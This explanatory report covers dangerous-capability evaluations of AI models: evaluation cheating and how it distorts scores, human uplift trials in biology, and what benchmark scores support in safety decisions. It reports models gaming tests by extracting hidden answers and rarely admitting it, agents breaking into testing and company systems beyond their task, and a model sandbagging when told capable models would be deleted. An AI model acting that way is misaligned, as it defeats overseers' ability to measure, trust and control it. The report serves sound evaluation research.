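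Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable way to detect cheating. The models AISI tested did not consistently admit it, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. AISI therefore has people read the transcripts before it publishes a capability result. It says that, as far as it knows, no model has cheated undetected in those results, but undetected cheating wouldn't show up in such a review.

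NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes several remedies. CAISI now runs coding tests offline and allows only approved websites in cyber tests. It also rewrote its instructions, because some rules had been missing or too broad. The earlier instructions for CVE-Bench, for example, did not tell models that they must use the named flaw. Attempts that achieve the required effect without using that flaw now count as failures.

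### METR's three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

How evaluators treat cheating can affect a score more than anything else. METR, a research non-profit, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

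METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

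In an invented example, a model attempts ten long tasks. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails the other three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester leaves out the four tasks it cheated on (three of six), and 70% if cheating counts as success. The correct rate depends on how many of those four tasks the model would have solved honestly, ranging from 30% if none to 70% if all four.

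Leaving out the attempts where the model cheated is fair only if the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, which is unlikely if it cheats mainly when a task is difficult. It also left METR with no results on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the middle estimate has such a wide interval.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Its judgement that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones may well be right, but it is based on other benchmark scores and the general trend rather than on this test. To get a usable measurement, a tester would have to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks.

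### When cheating is itself evidence of ability

NIST defines cheating by what the evaluator intended to measure, whether or not the model broke a stated rule. This makes sense for deciding whether a score is valid. But in a cyber test, getting round a restriction may take the kind of skill the evaluator is worried about, so a run can fail the assigned task and still reveal something dangerous.

| Shortcut | Claim that it undermines | Ability that it may show |
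|---|---|---|
| Looking up a walkthrough | The model can find the weakness itself. | The model can find and follow published instructions. |
| Flooding a server instead of using the named flaw | The model can exploit that flaw. | The model can take a poorly protected server offline. |
| Adding special cases to pass a software test | The model can repair the software. | The model can work out what the test checks. |
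| Breaking into the testing system | The model can do the assigned task. | The model can attack a real system. |

It helps to check whether the shortcut would be available outside the test. No walkthrough exists for a flaw that nobody has discovered, so a model that relies on walkthroughs poses little danger with such flaws. For a known flaw, a real attacker can look up a published solution just as the model did. Blocking the internet in that case isolates the model's own skill better, but may underestimate what the model could do in practice. CAISI lets models download a program's source code because human security researchers often do so.

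Attacks on the testing system deserve the most attention, because the target is real and nobody has planted a weakness in it. AISI once gave a model a task that a configuration mistake had made impossible. The model tried to get into AISI's systems by writing and running code on an outside service, and set off a security alert. The attempt failed, so it is better evidence of persistence than of skill. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* mentions, OpenAI's agents broke into a real company's systems during a cyber evaluation.

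Incidents like these can't replace a benchmark score, because testers don't choose the target or its difficulty and rarely know how many other attempts failed. An incident can show that a model can do something, but not how reliably. It makes sense to mark the run as a failure on the assigned task and report the incident separately, so that the score doesn't hide it.

The distinction is harder to draw when a test has no intended solution. The models in Zero Energy exploited a mistake in the network's set-up. AISI had not meant to leave this or any other way in, and real networks contain mistakes too, so exploiting it was a legitimate part of the attack. However, it makes the test weaker evidence of whether the models could have broken through the outer defences.

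## Whether benchmark scores predict what people achieve with a model

Most of the tests so far measure what a model does by itself, but much of the concern about hazardous models is about what a person could do with one. Only a trial with human participants measures that directly. Such a trial can also check benchmarks against an outcome that no benchmark contains, such as healthy cells growing in a dish. If people do better in the laboratory when they have a model that scores well on biology questions, the questions have some predictive validity.

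In a post for METR (2026), a researcher who helped run a laboratory trial in the summer of 2025 explains that models had high scores on virology questions, but it was still unclear whether novices could use the models to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do.

### Capability and uplift

These trials measure uplift, which differs from capability. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that uplift usually means a change in what people can do, or how well they do it, caused by access to AI. Trials on hazardous subjects generally compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet.

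A simple formula shows why uplift depends on more than the model:

uplift = *u*(*p* − *b*)

Here *b* is the share of people who succeed without the model, *p* is the share who would succeed if they obtained the model's best advice and followed it, and *u* is the share who do both. The formula assumes that everyone else succeeds at rate *b*.

Suppose a model correctly tells cooks where to store low-sugar jam 90% of the time, and only 10% of cooks would otherwise get it right. If every cook asks the model and follows its advice, the uplift is 80 percentage points. If only half of them do, the uplift is 40 points. If 85% of cooks already get it right because the sugar packet has storage instructions, the uplift is at most 5 points, even though the model is as capable as before.

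A benchmark score is evidence only about part of *p*. Putting a jar in the fridge takes no skill, but in a laboratory *p* also depends on whether people can physically do what the advice describes.

### Novices with models on computer-based tasks

In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues, mostly from SecureBio and the AI company Scale AI, reported that models gave people a large uplift on biology tasks done at a computer. They used eight sets of tasks, including VCT and ABC-Bench, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program in Python, did the coding and design tasks, typically one each, either with or without models.

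| Test | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Fragment Design (ABC-Bench) | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices' accuracy was about 5% without models and a little under 18% with them, or about three and a half times as high. The paper describes the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate overall, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so they grow faster than accuracy does. Starting from 5%, the confidence interval corresponds to an accuracy of between 12% and 27% with models.

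All-or-nothing scoring also makes the ratio larger. If each item had seven statements and errors were independent, the fivefold rise on VCT would correspond to an increase from 65% to 83% in the share of statements judged correctly, which is a real but much smaller improvement.

The study mostly measures outcomes with benchmark items. It therefore shows that novices who use a model can achieve much of its benchmark performance, but not that they could put the answers to use. Fragment Design is an exception, because a program checks whether the design works. On the multiple-response tests, the novices and the models saw the same lists of statements, so any cues in the wording could have helped both.

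Models provided no uplift on Long-Form Virology, a design task. Both groups received the published paper that describes the method. Zhang and colleagues think this changed the task from finding information to interpreting it. In terms of the formula, the paper raised *b*. Zhang and colleagues also accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions, so scores on this task are less reliable than scores on the others.

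### Why novices scored lower than the models

On most of the tests, the best model working alone outscored the novices who had models. It scored 49.2% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, where the novices scored 25.3%, and 60.5% on LAB-Bench, where they scored 42.2%. The novices would have nearly doubled their score on the first test by submitting that model's answers unchanged, although they had no way of knowing which model was best.

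The novices could paste in complete questions written by experts, so trouble describing the problem can't explain much of this loss. More likely, they had trouble deciding which answers to trust. About 83% tried to check what a model told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when models gave different answers. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Checking helps only if the person can tell a good answer from a bad one, and participants with models scored only about 45% on average even when they said they were 100% confident.

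The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, on which novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But a few participants found the questions online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early, so the result is weak evidence that people with models do better than models alone.

These novices were also not typical in every respect, because some had evaluated language models or written prompts before. The ten people without a science background answered many questions, but ten is a small sample for judging how novices in general use models.

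### The Active Site laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with physical outcomes. Active Site, a non-profit, ran the trial from June to August 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Everyone first received four hours of training in using models. Active Site then randomly assigned 77 people to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants in both groups could attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions.

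The five tasks represent steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but each used separate, harmless materials. Participants received a goal for each task but no procedure. They had to choose the materials they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. Assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which were cell culture, molecular cloning (joining pieces of DNA and copying them in bacteria) and virus production. Four people with models completed all three, as did five people without them.

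| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

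None of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture came closest (*p* = 0.059), and the group with models also finished that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in cell culture was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and significant. However, excluding people who dropped out weakens random assignment's protection against bias, and making several comparisons raises the chance that one will be significant by luck.

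After the trial, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical analysis. They estimate that models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, but the data are compatible with a small harm.

The group with models also got further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of that group completed the step. Completing some of these steps shows very little ability, though. Saying that one has started a task counts as a step, and so does requesting materials, even the wrong ones. Confident but mistaken advice would help people complete both. Later steps depend on a physical result, so they are better evidence of a benefit.

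The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the 4.16 from Zhang and colleagues' study with this trial's result and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital work than for physical work. That may well be true, but the 4.16 is an odds ratio, while this trial's 1.42 is a ratio of success rates. Expressed as a ratio of success rates, Zhang and colleagues' result is about 3.5. The two studies also differ in their participants, tasks and scoring, so the remaining gap doesn't measure only the difference between digital and physical work.

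### What graded plans can show

Researchers can't ask participants to carry out an attack, but they can ask them to plan one and have experts judge the plan. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, did this with an unreleased model in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). They report 67 expert graders and 527 participants with limited knowledge of the relevant science, though the group sizes in their table add up to 531.

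One group planned with the model from the start. Another used only the internet on the first day, then revised its plans with the model on the second. A third group used only the internet and stopped after the first day. At least four graders scored each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model. They rated each stage on criteria including accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success.

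Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as "material uplift" only if, on at least one measure, it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised plans. The model met this threshold only in the radiological domain. The developers then added safety training and updated their content filter, and they report that the model no longer met the threshold when retested.

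The graders separately rated the quality of the model's instruction as expert level or above for 69% of the chemical plans, 68% of the radiological ones, 26% of the nuclear ones and 19% of the biological ones. Instruction was about equally good in the chemical and radiological domains, but only the radiological domain showed material uplift. This is fairly direct evidence that the quality of a model's output doesn't determine how much it adds to what people can already do.

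The revised plans are harder to interpret because the group that never had the model did not get a second day. It is therefore unclear how much people would have improved their plans just by having more time. Requiring an improvement in plans written from scratch as well reduces this problem. But a real improvement could fall short of this strict rule, so "no material uplift" doesn't rule out uplift.

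Grading a plan can reveal a missing step, a factual error or stages that don't fit together, so it is better than separate questions at testing whether someone can combine what they know. But it can't show whether the person who wrote the plan could carry it out. A cook could write an excellent plan for making 50 jars of marmalade and still burn the first batch. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the graders' estimates of success are projections, and there are no completed attempts to check them against.

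Graders may also reward style, as they can with other free-form answers. In the computer-based study, answers from people with models were about 38 words longer on average and more often contained step-by-step lists. Graders can still see such differences when they aren't told which group wrote a plan.

Smaller trials of this kind are inconclusive. Gupta and colleagues cite an earlier RAND trial in which 15 teams planned biological attacks, some with models from summer 2023. It found no significant difference in viability between plans made with and without the models.

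### Wrong advice in the cloning task

Molecular cloning is the most informative task for explaining why the laboratory trial's results fell short of the benchmark scores. Much of the difficulty came before the physical lab work, when participants had to compare DNA sequences, choose the right fragments from a set of 17, and select the chemicals and enzymes for joining them.

In the transcripts, models often gave participants incorrect sequences and reagents. Participants with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than those without, but both groups requested the correct materials at about the same rate. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

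This looks very much like formal capability without functional capability. Hong and colleagues chose these models partly for their scores on VCT, ProtocolQA and benchmark questions about cloning. Those scores did not carry over to the help participants needed, at least when novices were asking.

*Why Didn't LLMs Uplift Novices in the Lab?*, a later analysis of the trial's transcripts by researchers from SecureBio and RAND, supports this interpretation. According to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire, the researchers found that models frequently gave incorrect advice and concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only obstacle.

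A wrong answer in a transcript doesn't prove that the model couldn't have given the right one, because the participant may have left out the target sequence or described the task badly. Claude Sonnet 4, which was available in the trial, did very well on Fragment Design when it could use software, and novices with models also did well. These results make it likely that some of the models could have given better help with cloning than participants received, although designing fragments is a different task from choosing them from a list.

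### Whether users failed to draw out the ability

VCT's questions include an expert's description of the problem, which novices in a laboratory don't have. Novices also have to ask useful follow-up questions and notice when an answer is wrong. Hong and colleagues suggest that this may explain why models seem to help trained researchers more than they helped these participants.

Participants sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, but those who used them more were not clearly more successful at cell culture. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple link between the amount of use and success. The estimate is too uncertain to support much of a conclusion, because it is compatible with heavier users having either lower odds of success than lighter users or nearly three times their odds. Participants who were struggling may also have asked for more help, which would hide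 a benefit from using the models.

Hong and colleagues also report that 40% of the group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might help a model diagnose a problem. The true share is probably lower, because the records from Claude did not include uploaded files, so the count covers only OpenAI's and Google's models.

Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, people with models came to think that the models had helped them less, while people without models increasingly believed that models would have helped. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration. These results could mean that the models gave poor advice, or that users didn't know how to get good advice from them.

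Testing users who had been better trained would help distinguish these explanations. If novices who had learned to give a model full sequences and check its output got the cloning materials right, the problem would be mostly how people used the models. If experts using the same models also received wrong sequences, the models would be the source of the errors.

### Whether manual skill was the obstacle

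Some biologists argue that the hard part of laboratory work is learning the manual skills, not finding instructions. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, compares laboratory biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone and failing many times. Even pipetting a small amount of liquid depends on the angle, the speed and the liquid's thickness, and students may need more than 50 attempts to get it right. If a lack of manual skill is the main obstacle, a model that gives perfect written advice will add little.

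The trial gives this view some support. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because a video can show a movement that text can only describe.

But the novices did better on the manual tasks than this argument suggests. Almost 80% met the standard for pipetting, and more than half of those without models kept cells alive through three rounds of growth, a task that specialists associate with learning from a mentor. Hong and colleagues say this rate was much higher than they had expected, although their sample size calculation had assumed a similar figure of 53%.

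Success rates were much lower for cloning, virus production and RNA measurement. All three required participants to choose materials, so a lack of manual skill is unlikely to explain all the failures. However, the tasks aren't directly comparable, because participants had less time for two of them. They could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, and RNA measurement only from session 23.

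For cloning, the best-supported explanation for failure is that the models gave wrong advice and novices could not recognise it as wrong. This involves weaknesses in both the models' answers and the users, and the trial's results don't show how much each contributed. A lack of manual skill probably limited success in other parts of the work, and may explain why many people who had good step-by-step instructions for cell culture still failed.

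### What the trial could have missed

The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect on the main outcome. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to complete the core tasks, but only about 6% of all participants did. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that with so few successes, one or two lucky people could change the result. If two more people with models had succeeded, that group would have been ahead, at 7.8%.

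Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise the rate to about 17%. The observed rates, 5.2% with a model and 6.6% without, are therefore not proof that models don't help. The trial is better evidence against very large effects, such as most novices completing the work once they have a model.

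Active Site argues that results on individual tasks are more informative because around half of participants succeeded at them. Around half did succeed at cell culture, but no more than a fifth of either group succeeded at cloning, virus production or RNA measurement.

Participants also mostly used older models: o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4. GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks of the trial. Newer models score far higher on some tests, and Hindustan Times reports that the latest ones scored between 55% and 61% on VCT without human help. More accurate advice would probably have helped most with cloning, where errors in the models' answers were a clear problem. But we can't infer the size of the improvement from the rise in scores, because it is unclear how well scores predict laboratory results.

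The trial may also understate what a determined person could achieve, because participants had only eight weeks and could not study outside the sessions. But they had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or join the separate tasks into one project, so the trial may instead overstate what such a person could achieve.

There seems to be no published laboratory trial of novices using models from 2026. In November 2026, Reflection AI said that its laboratory trials were at an early stage. It had completed a small trial in which novices spent five hours planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either its Beam model or Kimi K3. Plans written with Beam scored lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants could use only their assigned model, so the trial doesn't measure what either model adds to an internet search.

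### Testing predictive validity directly

Participants in both the computer-based study and the Active Site trial could switch between several strong models, so the uplift from each model can't be compared with its benchmark score. The two studies measure only how much people gained from a group of models that all scored fairly well, not whether higher-scoring models give more uplift.

Before the results of the laboratory trial were known, subject experts and forecasters with strong records predicted that 27% of people with models and 12% of people without them would complete the core tasks. Both figures were too high, and 27% is well above the range consistent with the observed 5.2%. The predicted ratio between the groups, 2.25, is just inside the trial's wide confidence interval. The forecasters clearly underestimated how hard the work was, but the trial can't show that they misjudged the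 relative benefit of having a model.

Agreement between benchmarks isn't a substitute for evidence of what people achieve with a model. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examines what scores on different benchmarks have in common, using a large set of results from a public leaderboard. Psychologists use factor analysis to find a small number of underlying abilities that could explain why people's scores on different tests rise and fall together. The usual version of this method, applied to language models, yielded one dominant factor that appears to be largely a stand-in for model size.

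Two biology benchmarks may therefore rank models in the same order mainly because larger models do better on both. That agreement would be weak evidence that either benchmark measures the ability to help someone in a laboratory. Kearns suggests that combining many imperfect benchmarks can estimate an ability better than any one of them. This works if their errors are unrelated, but tests in the same format may contain the same cues, and averaging doesn't remove shared errors.

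Kearns also developed a method that separates size from more specific abilities, and it predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the analysis more accurately than an existing approach. This is useful progress, but the method still predicts benchmark scores, and the leaderboard data doesn't include what people achieved with a model.

A direct test would give separate groups of people models with low, medium and high benchmark scores, and check whether uplift rises with the score. It would need many more participants than Active Site had. With the same kind of one-sided test, a trial would need roughly 440 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in success from 6.6% to 12.3%. Tasks that about half of people complete are more practical, because detecting a difference as large as the one in cell culture would take about 220 people per group.

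## What a score can support in a safety decision

A developer usually has benchmark scores for a new model long before anyone tests it in a trial with people, and may have to choose safeguards based largely on those scores. A common view is that a low score on a dangerous capability benchmark suggests safety, while a high score is ambiguous. Li and colleagues say this about WMDP, and Ho and Berg say it about biology benchmarks in general. The reasoning is that someone who wants to make a weapon needs the knowledge these benchmarks test, but also needs much more.

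Both halves of this view depend on how often models with the functional capability pass the test and how often models without it pass.

### Updating on a pass or a fail

Suppose a food company wants a model that can reliably tell customers how to store homemade preserves. Based on similar models, it estimates a 20% chance that a new model can do this. It then gives the model a multiple-choice test with a pass mark. Models with the ability pass 95% of the time, but models without it still pass 60% of the time because they use cues in the options or recall facts that they can't apply.

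Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would have the ability, and 190 of them would pass. Of the 800 without it, 480 would pass. So 190 of the 670 models that pass have the ability, or 28%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(ability given a pass) = (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.28

If the company improves the test so that only 10% of models without the ability pass, a pass raises the probability to 70%.

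A fail is much more informative on the original test. Only 10 of the 200 models with the ability fail, compared with 320 of the 800 without it, so a fail lowers the probability that a model has the ability from 20% to 3%. The common view is correct about a test like this one.

But suppose only 50% of the models with the ability pass, because some refuse to answer or don't make a full effort. Then 100 models with the ability fail, along with the same 320 without it, so the probability that a model has the ability after it fails is 24%. This is higher than the 20% the company started with, because models with the ability now fail more often than models without it.

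| Pass rate with the ability | Pass rate without it | Probability after a pass | Probability after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 28% | 3% |
| 95% | 10% | 70% | 1% |
| 50% | 60% | 17% | 24% |
| 50% | 10% | 56% | 12% |

A low score is reassuring only if a model with the ability being tested would rarely score low. High scores are ambiguous only when models without the ability often get them too, and a better test can make this less common.

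The starting probability also matters. If the company had started at 50%, a pass on the original test would have raised the probability to 61%, and a fail would have lowered it to 11%, which is too high to ignore if the possible harm is severe.

Running more tests may add little evidence that a model has an ability. If a model passes two tests that 60% of models without the ability also pass, and the errors on the two tests are independent, the second pass raises the probability that the model has the ability from 28% to 39%. If both tests contain the same cues and the same models pass both, the probability stays at 28%. Passing one test that only 10% of models without the ability pass is stronger evidence than passing several tests that share a weakness.

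All these rates are invented. To measure them for WMDP or VCT, evaluators would need to know, from some source other than the benchmark, which models in a group have the hazardous ability and which lack it. In practice, they have to estimate the rates from evidence about cues, formats and refusals.

### Why a capable model may score low

Refusals are the most visible cause. Reflection AI didn't count them separately on VCT, but it did on World-Class Biology, a set of 96 free-response questions about research problems. Beam answered 37.9% correctly and refused 4.9%. Excluding the refusals raises its score to 39.8%, and counting them all as correct would raise it to only about 43%. Refusals make little difference there, but they can determine the result elsewhere, as on the ABC-Bench task that several models refused every time.

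A refusal is also weak evidence of what a persistent user could get. On BioTIER, which tests whether models decline hazardous biology requests, Beam refused 64.6% of the 398 requests it was supposed to refuse, the second-highest rate among 13 models. It still answered about a third of those requests. Reflection AI notes that single requests don't show how a model would respond to someone who keeps adapting the question. When a model refuses, an evaluator can test a version without the refusal training to measure its knowledge.

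Weak elicitation is harder to spot, because the model answers normally but not as well as it could. Reflection AI tested the models at their highest reasoning effort on the biology questions. For WMDP's chemistry items, it used the benchmark's standard method, which gives the model no chance to reason. Beam scored 62.4% on these items, where the models' scores ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%, and Reflection AI describes this as limited capability. The score may partly reflect the method, because Beam is a reasoning model and anyone using it for chemistry would let it reason first.

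Averaging over attempts can also understate what a model can do. On ABC-Bench's screening task, Beam averaged 27.9% and came eleventh of 13. When only the best of three attempts at each problem counted, it scored 51.6% and came fifth. The average is a fair measure of Beam's reliability, but the best-of-three score is more relevant to a user who can tell which attempt is best.

Outside reviewers can check for this problem. Amazon asked METR to assess whether Nova 2.0 Lite could automate AI research. According to Krishna and colleagues, METR relied mainly on Amazon's own results and transcripts, and other information from Amazon helped METR rule out severe under-elicitation. This check is useful, but it doesn't exclude moderate under-elicitation, and it covered AI research rather than weapons.

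A model may also score low because it lacks tools or documents that a real user would provide. The biology models trained on filtered data did well once they had the right abstract. In Amazon's cyber tests, Nova 2.0 Lite recovered hidden data from network traffic only when a person guided it through the analysis. It would fail this task if tested alone, even though a user with some experience might provide the same guidance.

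The most troubling cause is deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging. Reflection AI tested for it by telling models that having advanced knowledge would lead to their deletion, then checking whether they gave wrong answers to questions they could otherwise answer. Beam sandbagged often enough to measure, and another model detected this with high accuracy by reading its responses. GLM-5.3-Flash, the comparison model, sandbagged too rarely to measure.

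This shows that Beam can withhold knowledge when a threat gives it an obvious reason to, and that a monitor can detect this in a staged case. It isn't evidence that Beam did so on the biology or chemistry tests, which included no such threat. It also doesn't show that a monitor would detect a model that underperformed without being prompted and wrote nothing about it.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Reflection AI looked for responses in which Beam mentioned being tested. Such remarks were about as common in its safety tests as in ordinary conversations, except in tests that tried to trick the model into unsafe answers. But as Reflection AI acknowledges, a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

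### How developers have moved from scores to decisions

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why the company released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than its earlier models. Anthropic's policy required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific or technical training to obtain, make or use CBRN weapons. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had this capability, though it did not conclude that it did. It said that it might remove the safeguards if further testing showed they were unnecessary.

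The evidence came mostly from performance on tasks and reports from experts. Opus 4 clearly outperformed Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some proxy tasks, and some outside experts who tried to get dangerous help from it reported that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4 had also improved, but Anthropic judged that it was not close to the threshold. The differences Anthropic lists between the two new models are in tasks on acquiring viruses, sessions with experts and the use of software tools, not in scores on knowledge questions.

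Knowledge questions were only one of about ten kinds of test that Anthropic ran for CBRN risks, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). The others included trials with people, long virology tasks and DNA design. Ho and Berg estimate that automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations, compared with 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

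The decision was based on an earlier plan as well as the results. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic planned to apply the stronger safeguards to its next most advanced model, whether or not it had established that they were necessary. It wanted the protections ready before a model required them, and it expected to need practice in running them.

Knowledge scores also had limited weight because of how Anthropic understood the threat. The experts it consulted thought AI would contribute mainly by helping with long processes that require repeated interactions. The safeguards are therefore not meant to stop users from obtaining single, commonly available facts, although they often do. A multiple-choice question tests knowledge at roughly that level, so a high score could come entirely from facts Anthropic wasn't trying to withhold.

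Outsiders can't check the more realistic tests. Ho and Berg point to the trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set its level of concern at five times that score. The resulting threshold of 125% makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%, and Anthropic did not publish the scoring range or the marking scheme.

OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology.

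By 2026, Anthropic's decisions were less clearly tied to a single threshold. *Section 2*, a summary of part of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that a policy adopted in February put less emphasis on whether a model had crossed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes one model released in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has additional safeguards that block some biology and cybersecurity tasks, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. An evaluation can therefore inform who gets which version, as well as whether to release the model.

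Amazon reached a more confident conclusion about Nova 2.0 Lite. Krishna and colleagues report that the model scored about 82% on WMDP's biology items, 71% on its chemistry items and 29% on VCT, above the expert average, but they still describe it as safe for public release. A model crosses Amazon's threshold only if it can give expert-level, interactive instruction that enables a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon, and none of these scores shows that Nova 2.0 Lite can do this.

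The most important evidence was a Nemesys Insights study with nearly 800 participants. It placed the model below the threshold overall but found that the model improved the technical parts of planning a radiological attack. Amazon responded with stronger filters and closer monitoring of radiological topics. A knowledge score alone could hardly have led to such specific safeguards.

Nova's cyber results show more directly why Amazon treated knowledge tests as a starting point. The model scored over 85% on two tests of security knowledge, but it improved mainly on the easy hacking challenges in Cybench. In one harder challenge, it identified a flaw in a program but didn't produce a working exploit.

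Krishna and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign both that Nova struggled with advanced exploitation and that its behaviour was in line with responsible security practice. The low score is evidence of limited ability if Nova couldn't write the exploit, but only weak evidence if it held back because of its safety training, since someone who got around the training might then obtain the exploit. The transcripts they describe look more like inability, because Nova also made plain mistakes, such as giving the wrong size for a stored value.

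Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that it doesn't materially add to the threat compared with similar open models. Beam beat the expert reference scores on all four biology knowledge tests, but this had little influence on the rating because other open models had also beaten those scores.

The report is unusually explicit about what its question scores leave out. It says VCT doesn't measure whether a model would give harmful help, whether anyone could carry out the work, or whether the model would improve a user's results. It also says the WMDP chemistry items don't test whether a model can use its knowledge in a multi-step task.

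Reflection AI is less careful about its small planning trial with novices, from which it concludes that neither model gives them material help. Most of the difference between the Beam and Kimi K3 groups came from one Kimi K3 user, who earned about 85% of that group's points, and the typical participant in both groups scored zero. But the trial had no group working without a model, and one of the ten Beam users produced a useful plan, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 39% at the 95% confidence level.

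Comparing a model with those already available makes sense when deciding whether one more release would change anything. If a dozen equally capable models are free to download, withholding the thirteenth achieves little. However, a "Limited" rating based on this comparison doesn't show whether the existing models are safe. Each release in a series could be rated "Limited" because it is only slightly more capable than the last, while the total risk grew considerably.

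### What EU rules ask evaluations to cover

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those that might pose "systemic risks", meaning severe, EU-wide harm. A Code of Practice turns these duties into specific commitments. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) lists 13 capabilities from the Code that bear on such risks, including CBRN and offensive cyber capabilities, manipulation, long-term planning, evading human oversight and automating AI research. The paper also lists nine tendencies, such as making up facts or breaking the law, because the Code distinguishes what a model can do from what it is likely to do.

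Prandi and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check 194,955 questions from six common benchmarks, including MMLU, TruthfulQA and Humanity's Last Exam, against these 22 categories. Only 17 questions tested CBRN capabilities, and 31 tested offensive cyber capabilities. None tested evading oversight, self-replication or automated AI research. The study classed more than half of the questions as tests of the tendency to make up facts, mostly because it put ordinary knowledge questions in that category.

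The exact figures are uncertain. Human experts labelled 597 questions to check Gemini's labels, and agreement was good overall, at 0.75 for capabilities, where 1 is perfect. But if only 17 of nearly 195,000 questions concern CBRN, the sample probably contains none of them, so the check provides almost no evidence of how well Gemini identifies such questions. The result also depends on what counts as coverage. When the researchers grouped categories into broader risks, coverage of CBRN rose from 17 questions to 3,396, because the broader CBRN group included categories such as lawlessness.

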